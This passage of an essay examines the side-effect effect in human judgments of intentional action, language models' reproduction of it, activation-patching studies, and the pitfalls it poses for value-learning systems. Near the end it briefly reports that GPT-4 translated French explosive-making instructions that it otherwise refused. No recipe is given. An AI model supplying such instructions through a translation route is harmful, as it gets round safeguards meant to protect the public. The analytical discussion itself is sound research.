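If the chairman approves the harmful program, the reader should think he is probably indifferent, but if he approves the helpful one, her view of him should barely change. Moral valence is evidence here because it affects how likely each kind of chairman is to approve the program. Uttich and Lombrozo call its influence "evidential, not constitutive". The concept of intentional action can be entirely morally neutral, and a reader with terrible values could reach the same conclusion if she knew what most chairmen care about.

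The calculation ends with a belief about indifference, so getting to "intentionally" takes another step. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that the chairman's choice shows he values the environment less than profit, and that people may treat this as enough of a desire or intention to harm it. Alternatively, people may think of intentional actions as choices between clear options, and someone who breaks a norm had the obvious option of following it. Readers rate the chairman's desire higher in the harm case than in the help case, as we would expect if they infer more about his mind from the harm. But Knobe could reply that people also apply the word "desire" relative to a default.

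### The chairman already says he doesn't care

One objection is that readers don't need to infer that the chairman is indifferent, because he says so in both stories. Suppose that his statement raises the probability of indifference to 0.99 before the reader considers what he approved. With the same figures as before, his approval then raises it to 0.999 in the harm case and leaves it at 0.990 in the help case. The difference between the cases falls from about 0.5 to about 0.009.

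The asymmetry comes back if readers doubt what the chairman says. Suppose his statement raises the probability that he doesn't care about the environment only to 0.6, perhaps because readers suspect a businessman of trying to sound tough. Approving the harmful program supports his statement and raises the probability to about 0.93, while approving the helpful one leaves it at about 0.59.

Uttich and Lombrozo have a different reply. The chairman expresses no concern for the environment in either story, but he has to choose between it and profit only in the harm case, and that choice shows how he ranks them. In the help case he can have both. However, someone who doesn't care *at all* about the environment must rank it below profit, so a reader who believes the chairman already knows his ranking in the help case too.

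One of their experiments tested whether readers learn anything beyond the stated indifference. They asked 156 students to predict what an agent would do the following month. Some students read the harm versions of two stories, some read the help versions, and others knew only the agent's job. One story was about the chairman, and the other was about a doctor whose treatment for high blood pressure also helps or hurts the patient's stomach problems, which the doctor says "are not our concern".

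Students thought the chairman was more likely to harm the environment and violate ethical standards in the future if he had harmed the environment than if he had helped it. In both versions he said he didn't care, so they must have learned something from what he did as well. His words seem to have mattered too, because across the two stories students predicted worse behavior from an agent who had helped than from one when they knew only his job.

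This is a real answer to the objection, but the students may have learned about the company rather than the chairman's mind. If a company's latest profitable program harmed the environment, its next one may well do so too, whatever the chairman is like. This explanation applies less to the prediction about ethical standards, where the evidence for a difference was weaker.

The doctor story is also a problem for the account. Students made nearly the same specific prediction about him whether his treatment had helped or hurt the patient's stomach, and the difference in their predictions about his ethics narrowly missed statistical significance. But 72 other people who judged the same stories rated the harm as much more intentional than the benefit (4.5 and 2.3 on a 7-point scale). If people call a side effect intentional because of what they have learned about the agent, the predictions should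 have differed more clearly.

### Changing the norm but not the outcome

In another experiment, Uttich and Lombrozo kept the side effect the same and changed only the norm. The chairman approves a program that has a 25% chance of harming the environment, and it does. An industry standard allows such programs only if the chance of harm is below a limit, which is 5% in one version and 45% in the other. In both versions, he says that he doesn't care.

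Across this and five similar pairs of stories, 300 students rated side effects as more intentional when they broke the norm. For the chairman's harm to the environment, the difference was too small to be reliable, so the researchers repeated that comparison with 431 people. The average rating was 5.0 when he broke the industry standard and 4.4 when he kept to it. The standard therefore had some effect, but only about a sixth as large as the difference between harm and help in *Many Labs 2*. Uttich and Lombrozo note that readers probably also applied the more general norm against harming the environment, which he broke in both versions.

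They also reversed the norms in an experiment where each of 96 students read one story. Those who read about a superhero's team gave the usual answers, rating a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one. Among those who read about a supervillain's henchmen, whose job is to do as much evil as possible, the asymmetry disappeared, and the averages leaned slightly the other way. The students themselves still thought the harm was bad and the help was good. It seems that people can judge an agent by the norms of his own group.

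This result counts against the view that readers' own moral judgments directly determine what they call intentional, but the default model can also explain it. If an ordinary henchman likes to do harm, the default attitude toward harm is positive, and a henchman who doesn't care falls below it. The study also had only eight students for each version of each story, and their predictions of what the henchmen would do next did not follow the pattern Uttich and Lombrozo expected.

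Later tests of the rational scientist view had mixed results. In *What matters when judging intentionality*, a doctoral thesis at the University of New South Wales, Papadopoulos described agents as having psychiatric disorders to change what participants considered normal for them. This did not change how intentional the side effects seemed, even when the stories stated the norms explicitly. He also tried making up norms for the side effects. An initial experiment found that these norms had no influence on judgments of intentionality, but later experiments with a North American sample and a more sensitive scale found that they did. He also found some evidence that people with better theory of mind show a larger side-effect effect, even after accounting for general intelligence. This is the opposite of what we would expect if poor mind reading caused the effect.

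### Two votes for the same computers

Quillien and German designed an experiment in which their account and the rational scientist view make different predictions. In the scenario, a university committee has two members. Mr. A almost always votes to approve requests, and Mr. B almost always votes against them. This time both vote to give Professor Smith new computers. In one version, the request needs both votes, and in the other, one vote is enough.

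Mr. B's vote is surprising in both versions, so it reveals more about what he wanted than Mr. A's routine approval does about Mr. A. On the rational scientist view, Mr. B should therefore seem to have acted more intentionally than Mr. A in both versions. Quillien and German predicted this result only when the request needed both votes, because Mr. A's approval was expected and Mr. B's vote decided the outcome. If one vote is enough, Mr. A would have secured the computers anyway, and Mr. B's vote seems to matter less. The table gives the average ratings from about 130 people, on a 7-point scale, for whether each man intentionally gave Professor Smith the computers.

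| | Mr. A (usual vote) | Mr. B (surprising vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Request needs both votes | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Request needs one vote | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Participants did think Mr. B's vote revealed more about what was important to him, and the difference was about the same in both versions. But when one vote was enough, they thought he acted less intentionally than Mr. A. So people don't always see behavior as more intentional when they learn more about the agent's mind from it.

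The experiment differs from the chairman's case because both men voted for the outcome itself rather than causing it as a side effect, and the norm Mr. B broke was only his own habit. The results therefore don't show whether readers of the harm case call the harm intentional partly because of what they have learned about the chairman. A closer test would give the company two indifferent chairmen, either of whom could start the program alone, so that it would still have gone ahead if one of them had cared about the environment. By Quillien and German's definition, the harm should then seem less intentional than with one chairman, while the default model gives no reason to expect a change.

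## Do language models judge side effects the same way?

A large language model may pick up the way people use "intentionally" without anyone meaning to teach it, because in pretraining it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text that people have written. Developers usually then fine-tune the model to answer questions and follow instructions, partly by giving it sample answers and partly by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Many people now ask these models what someone else meant or wanted, and a system that learns human values could use one to interpret behavior. If the model shares the human asymmetry, the system could inherit it.

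This also matters to social scientists, some of whom use language models as stand-ins for human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a proposal to try out a planned study on a model before running it on people. Early results were encouraging. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at .95 with people's ratings. But a model can rank scenarios as people do and still give a very different spread of answers to an individual scenario, as happened with the chairman story.

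### The chairman story in 2023

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave GPT-3.5 the harm case in 520 separate runs and the help case in another 520. A model's answers can vary between runs because it chooses its words partly at random, but GPT-3.5 gave the chairman the maximum blame in all 520 harm runs and the maximum praise in 516 of the help runs. People in *Many Labs 2* gave him little praise, with an average of 2.5 on the same 7-point scale.

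When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, 94% of runs still gave the maximum blame, but only 3.5% gave the maximum praise, and nearly all the rest gave none. In both orders, the model usually answered the praise question with the last option listed. This suggests that the order of the options determined its usual answer about praise, while its answer about blame seems to have depended on the story.

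These results concern blame and praise. Park and colleagues also asked whether the chairman acted intentionally, but they don't report the answers to that question. They abandoned their planned analysis because the other answers were so uniform.

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) ran four models 100 times each, dividing the runs between a case with a harmful side effect and one with a helpful side effect. GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional in every valid run and the help intentional in none. Meta's Llama 2 Chat showed a weaker asymmetry in the same direction.

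The gap for the first three models is therefore 100 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's experiment. A model that always gives the majority's answer will turn any such gap into one of 100 points, so the larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models have a stronger version of whatever produces the effect in people. The story may also have been in the models' training data, since philosophers and psychologists have been writing about it and people's answers to it for 20 years.

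Claude 2.1's judgments of intentionality separated the two cases perfectly, even though its ratings of blame and praise differed much less than those of the other models. In this model, at least, a sharp difference in intentionality did not require an equally sharp difference in blame.

### Before and after fine-tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) used less famous stories and compared models before and after fine-tuning. Of its 80 short scenarios, based on the set by Ngo and colleagues, half had a bad side effect and half had a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to make a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the babies' deaths.

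The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in an earlier study. The table gives each model's average ratings and its size in billions of parameters (B). The gap is the average for harm minus the average for help.

| Model | Pretrained: harm, help | Gap | Fine-tuned: harm, help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.63, 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97, 5.27 | 1.70 |
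| Llama 8B | 5.59, 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15, 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61, 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06, 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2B | 3.56, 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76, 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 9B | 4.76, 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92, 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 27B | 4.83, 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83, 3.76 | 6.07 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap between harm and help ratings in all six models. It also raised the help ratings in every model except the largest. After fine-tuning, four of the six rated good side effects above 5, the midpoint of the scale. Like people, these four rated harm as more intentional than help, but they leaned toward calling help intentional too, while most people deny that the chairman helped intentionally.

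Part of this rise may come from a general bias toward certain answers. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that researchers at University College London found that language models tend to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay on it. If fine-tuning can bias a model toward "no" whatever the question, it might also bias one toward high numbers. That would raise both averages, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the average for harm rose more than the average for help.

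For comparison, Raimondi and colleagues use an earlier study in which people gave average ratings of 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15. They describe their results as consistent with evidence that language models often amplify human biases, but only the two larger Gemma models had a wider gap than people did. The comparison is also very rough, because the human study had 22 participants, who rated only 20 of the 80 scenarios. Some of the difference could come from which scenarios were used.

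The gap grew with model size in the Gemma family but was about the same in the two Llama models. All six models are small by current standards and date from 2023 or 2024. Running each model 283 times shows precisely how it responds to one prompt, but not how it would respond to another. Raimondi and colleagues kept the wording fixed because even minor rephrasing can change people's moral judgments. That sensitivity is also a good reason to test several wordings, especially since GPT-3.5 reversed its answer about praise when the options were swapped.

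### Were the pretrained models neutral?

Raimondi and colleagues treat the pretrained models as unbiased, but a small gap between the harm and help ratings could also mean that a model wasn't answering the question. A pretrained model has learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, so it may write a number after the word "Answer" that depends little on the story. Picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would give an average of about 5 in both cases, and the pretrained Llama 8B averaged 5.6 for harm and 5.4 for help.

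An easy check is to ask the same models about someone who kills on purpose and someone who kills by accident. If a model rates both about the same, its equal ratings for good and bad side effects are not evidence that it is neutral.

Some of the pretrained models may also have had a slight asymmetry already. The gap of 0.51 in Gemma 9B is too large to come from random variation between runs. We might expect a model to learn such an asymmetry from ordinary text. *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026) examines "intentionally" in a large collection of American English, where the word occurs 7,511 times. It appears mostly with words for violence, deception and other bad acts, and fewer than 10% of its uses are in positive contexts. The adjective that most often follows it is "misleading".

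Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry is latent in pretrained models and that fine-tuning amplifies it. In their view, predicting the next word teaches a model which words occur together but doesn't force it to make consistent judgments, whereas fine-tuning encourages it to. Other research makes it plausible that pretraining provides some of what the asymmetry requires. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can detect moral categories inside language models, apparently without the models having been trained to represent them. If so, fine-tuning may teach a model to use in its answers a moral distinction it could already draw.

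A pretrained model only continues text, so asking it for a rating from 0 to 10 is a poor way to look for a latent asymmetry. A more natural test would give the model each story and compare how likely it is to write "intentionally" before "harmed the environment" in the harm story and before "helped the environment" in the help story.

### Swapping activations between models

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for where in the model the effect arises. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer receives long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text as processed so far, adjusts them, and passes them to the next layer. The model computes its answer from the last layer's activations.

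The researchers first compared the average activations for harm scenarios with those for help scenarios. The two hardly differed in the pretrained models but differed clearly in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned models. This doesn't show that those layers compute judgments of intentionality, because any model that distinguishes killing babies from saving them must represent the two stories differently somewhere, even if it rates them as equally intentional.

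The second experiment intervened in the process, using a method called layer patching:

1. Give the same scenario to the pretrained model and the fine-tuned one.
2. Stop the fine-tuned model at a chosen layer and replace its activations with those of the pretrained model at the same layer.
3. Let the fine-tuned model finish from there, and record its rating.
4. Do this for every scenario, calculate the gap, and start again with another layer.

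Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a specific set of layers and that patching one of them can remove it without retraining the model.

However, the activations at any layer depend on all the layers before it, so patching Mistral at layer 15 in effect joins the first 15 layers of the pretrained model to the remaining layers of the fine-tuned one. The patching results therefore suggest that the later layers don't produce the gap by themselves, but don't show which layer does.

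The gap would also be zero if the patched models gave every story the same rating. Raimondi and colleagues report the gap after patching but not the average ratings behind it, so we can't tell whether the patched models still distinguished intentional acts from unintentional ones.

They did use four standard tests to check whether patching damaged other abilities. The table gives percentage scores on two of them: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

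| Test and model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 8B | 63.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| MMLU, Gemma 9B | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 8B | 45.1 | 54.1 | 53.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B | 42.6 | 55.9 | 46.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma 9B | 45.4 | 60.2 | 55.4 |

Patching lowered the fine-tuned models' average scores across the four tests by about 1 percentage point or less, which Raimondi and colleagues take as a sign of surgical precision. But some scores on individual tests changed more, in both directions. Mistral gained 5.9 points on MMLU and lost 9.8 on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, all three patched models ended up close to their pretrained scores. Patching therefore seems to undo a good deal of the fine-tuning, and the gap between harm and help may disappear along with many other effects of fine-tuning.

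Researchers could locate the effect more precisely by replacing only what a single layer adds to the activations, leaving the earlier layers' contributions unchanged. They could also copy activations in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model to the pretrained one, to see at which layer a gap first appears.

### Which part of fine-tuning is responsible?

Fine-tuning usually includes instruction training, in which the model learns from sample answers, and often preference training, in which it learns from people's ratings of its answers. Llama 2 Chat, for example, went through both. Either could plausibly widen the gap. Instruction training might teach a model to answer the question, which would reveal an asymmetry it had already learned from text. Preference training might add to the asymmetry if raters favor answers that condemn people who do harm.

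Raimondi and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because they compared only the pretrained models with the finished ones. They note that the gap appeared in three model families with very different fine-tuning, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the details of one company's method. A developer could tell the explanations apart by giving the same scenarios to a model after each stage of training. If most of the gap appeared after instruction training, changing how people rate answers would probably do little to remove it.

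### Newer models

We know of no test of the side-effect effect on models released in 2026, and the older results may not apply to them. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), an experiment on legal judgment, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every case. The slightly older GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout followed it less often than human judges did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also work through a problem before answering, whereas Almeida and colleagues told their models to answer with only a number.

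*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models by adding positive or negative emotions to descriptions of an action. The models generally rated the action as more acceptable when the emotions were positive and less acceptable when they were negative, but the more capable models were less susceptible. We would expect the opposite from the Gemma results, where the largest model had the widest gap.

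*Value Entanglement* (2026) found that in some models, moral content affects ratings that should have nothing to do with morality, such as how grammatical a sentence is or the economic value of something. The emotional tone of the sentences did not explain the effect on grammar, though it may have contributed to the effect on economic value in some models. If a model's view of what is right can influence its ratings of grammar, it could also influence its judgments of what someone intended.

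None of the experiments on side effects directly tested how well a model identifies an agent's goals. They asked whether the agent acted "intentionally", and people often call a harm intentional even when they don't think the agent was trying to cause it. A model that has learned to use the word as people do might still identify the agent's goals correctly. Whether we should want it to share the human usage is a separate question. Researchers should ask people separately about knowledge, aims and blame, and doing the same with a model would also test how well it identifies goals. They could ask the model each question in a separate run, so that one answer can't influence the next.

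## Where would moral valence enter a system that learns values?

A language model that uses "intentionally" as people do will mislead a value-learning system only if the system relies on that word or on similar judgments. Many such systems don't classify what people do as intentional or unintentional. Moral valence could still enter through the choices a system observes, the way people describe one another's goals, the definition of intention that designers write into the system, or the system's assumptions about which of a person's actions are mistakes.

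### Learning from choices alone

Plain inverse reinforcement learning uses only a record of what someone did. Nobody tells the system whether the person acted intentionally, so the asymmetry in how people use the word "intentional" can't affect the result.

Such a system can learn little from the chairman's approval about how he values the side effect. Suppose the profit is worth 5 points to him and avoiding the harm is worth w points. He starts the harmful program only if w is below 5, so he may be indifferent to the harm (w = 0), dislike it a good deal (w = 4) or be eager to cause it (w = −20). If helping the environment is also worth w points to him, he starts the helpful program only if 5 + w is above zero, so w must be above −5. The two limits are equally far from zero, and neither depends on whether the outcome is good.

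Further choices would narrow the range:

| Program | His choice | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a profit worth 5 | Starts it | w is below 5 |
| Helpful, with a profit worth 5 | Starts it | w is above −5 |
| Harmful, with a profit worth 0.1 | Starts it | w is below 0.1 |
| Harmful, with a loss worth 0.1 | Rejects it | w is above −0.1 |

A chairman who made all four choices would be close to indifferent, as he says he is. If he wanted the harm, he would accept a small loss to bring it about.

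Engineers already learn trade-offs this way on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Hills are often a side effect of avoiding traffic, so the system has no reason to infer that a driver who accepts them likes them.

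Observing more choices can't settle every question about what a person values. Suppose the chairman approves 95% of the profitable programs he sees. A system could assign a reward of log 0.95 (about −0.05) to approving and log 0.05 (about −3) to rejecting. As Rawat and Rust point out, a reward function of this kind always fits the observed behavior perfectly. But it doesn't include profit or the environment, so it can't predict what he would do if a new tax made pollution expensive. To rule it out, researchers have to restrict the form of the reward function, such as by assuming which features of an outcome can matter, or fix the value of one option in advance.

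The problem is worse if the person is still learning to act well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that for one broad class of learners, behavior reveals only which action the learner prefers in each situation, and nothing general about how she ranks the others.

The chairman's choice also doesn't reveal whether he foresaw the harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer can't infer from an AI system's behavior alone how the system perceives the harm its decisions may do. Their proof is about AI systems, but the same difficulty arises with people. A chairman who knew about the harm and one who had never heard of it could leave identical records, although the harm is a side effect in the first case and an accident in the second.

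Moral valence matters here only because it is related to what people usually want. Most people would rather not harm the environment, so a well-informed system starts out expecting w to be positive. It then learns more from a chairman who approves a harmful program than from one who approves a helpful program, as in Uttich and Lombrozo's rational scientist view. The system is misled only if this expectation is wrong about the people it observes. Of the four ways moral valence could enter, this one gives human moral judgment the least influence.

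### Learning from what people say about others

People care about many things that their recorded choices don't reveal, so designers may also want a system to learn from descriptions of what others were trying to do. If those descriptions use the word "intentionally", the system can badly misjudge what those people were aiming for.

In an example with invented numbers, a system estimates whether an outcome was one of the chairman's goals, starting from a probability of 0.1. Ten people say whether he brought the outcome about intentionally. The system treats their answers as independent, with each person saying "yes" with probability 0.9 if the outcome was a goal and 0.2 if it wasn't. Eight say "yes" in the harm case and two in the help case, which is close to the proportions Knobe found.

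| | Harm case | Help case |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Probability of these answers if it was a goal | 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0043 | 0.9² × 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.000000008 |
| Probability of these answers if it wasn't | 0.2⁸ × 0.8² ≈ 0.0000016 | 0.2² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.0067 |
| Resulting probability that it was a goal | 99.7% | About 1 in 7.5 million |

The system now assigns a probability close to 1 to the chairman having wanted to harm the environment, which contradicts the story. It gets the help case right, but only because people happen to say "no" when asked whether he helped intentionally.

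More raters would make the system more confident without making it more accurate, because they all use the word in the same way. The result also depends heavily on how many people say "yes". With six "yes" answers out of ten, the calculated probability that the harm was a goal is 18%, and with seven it is 89%. In Lau and Reisenzein's German experiments, the share of people who called the chairman's harm intentional ranged from 58% to 76%, so the system's conclusion could depend on which group answered.

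The system wrongly assumes that people say "yes" only 20% of the time when an outcome wasn't a goal. For the chairman's harm, the true figure is about 80%. If the system used 80% in the harm case, the same eight answers would leave it with a probability of 7%. But to use different figures for harm and help, it would need to know which outcomes the raters consider bad, which requires a model of their moral judgments.

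*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) has the outline of such a model. It treats the intentionality that people infer as a function of the agent's actual intentionality and the valence of the outcome, and it cites the Knobe effect as evidence. A system could invert this function to recover the agent's actual intentionality only if it knew the function accurately. The studies of ministers, snipers and Samoan chiefs suggest that the function would have to vary with the agent's role and the observer's culture.

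Even a system that corrects accurately for the side-effect effect would often fail to recognize real malice. If people say "yes" when asked whether a harm was intentional 90% of the time when it was a goal and 80% of the time when it wasn't, a "yes" is only weak evidence that the harm was a goal. Ten "yes" answers out of ten would raise the probability that the agent wanted the harm only from 10% to 27%.

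Asking whether it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment works much better. When Knobe asked this, 29% of people said "yes". If three out of ten people say "yes", the system's original assumptions give a probability of about 1 in 200,000 that harm was his goal. Moral judgment would still have some influence on the answers, since people are also more willing to say that the chairman desired the harm than that he desired the help, but it would seldom reverse the conclusion.

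Replacing the human raters with simulated ones wouldn't avoid the problem. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recreates Knobe's two experiments to test whether AI agents can stand in for human participants, and an agent scores well on them by reproducing the asymmetry. So the better a simulated rater scores, the more it will mislead a system that takes "intentionally" to mean "as a goal".

### Writing the definition of intention by hand

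Designers can avoid relying on ordinary usage by defining intention themselves. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) defines it using a diagram that links an agent's possible actions to their outcomes, and those outcomes to how much the agent values them. The agent's plan is the one with the highest expected value. The intended outcomes are the smallest set of foreseen outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change which plan is best. The other foreseen outcomes are side effects.

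In the main example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. She would still throw the switch if the one person would survive, so she doesn't intend that death. She would have no reason to throw it if the five weren't there, so she intends to save them. In another version, the side track loops back, and the trolley will hit the five unless the one man's body stops it. Here she intends the trolley to hit him, because the plan depends on it. But she doesn't intend his death, because the plan would work equally well if he survived.

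In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a related test for AI systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for her had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he could get the money without a fire, he would have no reason to start one, so he intends to get the money. But he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

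Both definitions give the same answer about the chairman. Starting the program is worth 5 points to him, and rejecting it is worth nothing. If the harm were guaranteed even without the program, rejecting it would still be worth nothing, so he doesn't intend the harm. If the profit were guaranteed, rejecting the program would be worth 5 points, as much as starting it, so he intends the profit. The calculation is the same in the help case.

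Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, objects to counterfactual definitions under which side effects are never intended. Under an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone who blows up a plane may not have intended the passengers' deaths. Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent, the legal idea that a person can also intend the nearly certain side effects of pursuing her aim.

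None of these definitions matches how people ordinarily use "intentionally":

| | Harm case | Help case |
|---|---|---|
| Intended, according to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues or Ward and colleagues | No | No |
| Obliquely intended, if the side effect is nearly certain | Yes | Yes |
| Most people: it was his intention | No | No |
| Most people: he did it intentionally | Yes | No |

Oblique intent may seem closer to ordinary usage than it is, because courts rarely have to decide whether someone intended a benefit. In the help case, it implies that the chairman intended to help the environment.

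Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues follow Bratman in distinguishing what an agent intends from what she does intentionally, and they apply "intentionally" to foreseen outcomes in general. By that usage, the chairman helped the environment intentionally, which most people deny. Ward and colleagues say their notion differs from intentional action and captures common sense, but they write that Bob destroyed the car unintentionally. Nobody seems to have asked ordinary speakers about Bob, but if he didn't care about the car, many would probably disagree.

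For value learning, this mismatch is an advantage. A system inferring the chairman's goal should conclude that it was profit in both cases. Moral valence would enter only if designers treated people's use of "intentionally" as the correct answer and adjusted the definition to fit it. Quillien and German's definition, which compares the agent with someone who has a normal attitude, fits ordinary usage better and would reproduce the asymmetry.

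A neutral definition still depends on what the system believes the agent wants. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer an agent's intentions, desires and norms together from the agent's action. The observer starts with expectations about what people want and which norms they follow. The observer then works out what someone with each combination of desires and norms would intend to do, and keeps the combinations that would lead to the observed action.

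In an experiment, 100 people judged a man called Hank who threw the switch. The number of strangers on each track varied, and sometimes his brother was on one of them. In every arrangement, people were more likely to say he threw it in order to save those on one track than to kill those on the other. They were most inclined to say he wanted to kill when throwing the switch saved no lives on balance or killed his brother. The model's predictions closely matched these answers under the assumption that few people want anyone to die.

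That assumption is about how common a desire is, so it can be accurate without any moral judgment. The close match (a correlation of .97) is only modest evidence that people reason this way, because the model had several adjustable parameters.

Ward and colleagues also show how to test for intention without knowing what the agent wants. The tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes course. They apply this to an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so it wasn't aiming to get the coin. We could similarly tell the chairman that another company will do the same harm whether or not he starts his program. If he starts it anyway, he wasn't trying to cause the harm.

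The test can fail if guaranteeing the outcome also changes something else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues think that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognize what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

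### Telling wants from mistakes

People forget, misjudge and give in to temptation, often in systematic ways. The examples so far have assumed instead that people choose well, apart from occasional errors. Because people make these systematic mistakes, a system has to infer both a person's reward function and her planner from the same behavior. The planner represents how she turns her wants into actions, including her mistakes.

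Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't separate an agent's reward function from its planner, the process that turns the reward function into behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. One such planner always produces the observed behavior, whatever the reward function is.

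These are some of the pairs that fit the chairman's behavior:

| Planner | Reward function | What he wants, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible | Positive for profit, zero for the environment | Profit |
| Does what he does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Nothing |
| Always picks the highest reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what he does |
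| Always picks the lowest reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Not to do any of it |
| The mostly sensible planner, reversed to seek what it would avoid | Negative for profit, zero for the environment | To avoid profit |

All five pairs predict the same behavior in every situation, so further observation can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in any circumstances. Choosing the wrong pair could be very harmful. Without more assumptions, whatever the system does to help the person, some reward function fits her behavior and makes that action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

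Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They argue that this makes things worse:

1. If we have a planner and a reward function that fit someone's behavior, we can work out the behavior by feeding one into the other. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than a program for the behavior alone.
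2. The absurd pairs, such as the planner that ignores its reward function, need only a program for the behavior and a few extra lines. They are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A sensible pair also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. It is therefore probably longer.

The first two steps amount to a proof, as long as we use a reasonable programming language. The third is a plausible conjecture. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. To give a sensible account of what they want, we would have to say how much this irrelevant number distorted each price, and why it seemed to matter more for chocolate than for wine.

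Favoring simpler explanations can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite. Given a sensible reward function and a planner that turns it into behavior, reversing both barely lengthens the program and leaves the behavior unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. They compare this to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is apt if the reward function is supposed to represent what should happen to the person, but if it only describes what she wants, the assumptions don't have to be moral. For example, "People usually choose what they expect will get them what they want" is a normative assumption in their sense, but it involves no judgment about whether any want is good.

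A common version of that assumption is that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that human behavior is too complicated for any simple model to capture, so any such model will always be partly wrong. They work out exactly how far behavior can depart from the standard models before a system draws false conclusions about the reward function.

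Designers might improve on the standard models by copying how people tell wants from mistakes. People often agree on which is which, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observation. Those assumptions could include moral judgments. Suppose a mother works every weekend and often says she wishes she spent more time with her children. One observer concludes that she wants a successful career and feels some pointless guilt. Another concludes that she wants to be with her children but can't stop working. If they disagree because one values careers more and the other values family life more, each has used their own values to decide which part of her behavior is a mistake.

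People's answers about Jim, whose feelings conflict with his beliefs about race, fit this pattern. They are more likely to treat a pull toward equality as something he values than a pull toward discrimination. In the terms used here, they put the good impulse in the reward function and the bad one in the planner.

Moral judgment has less influence on how we interpret the chairman, because his words and actions agree. It has the most influence on how we interpret people who are torn, and more data about their behavior can't remove it. Designers can only replace it with some other assumption about what counts as a mistake.

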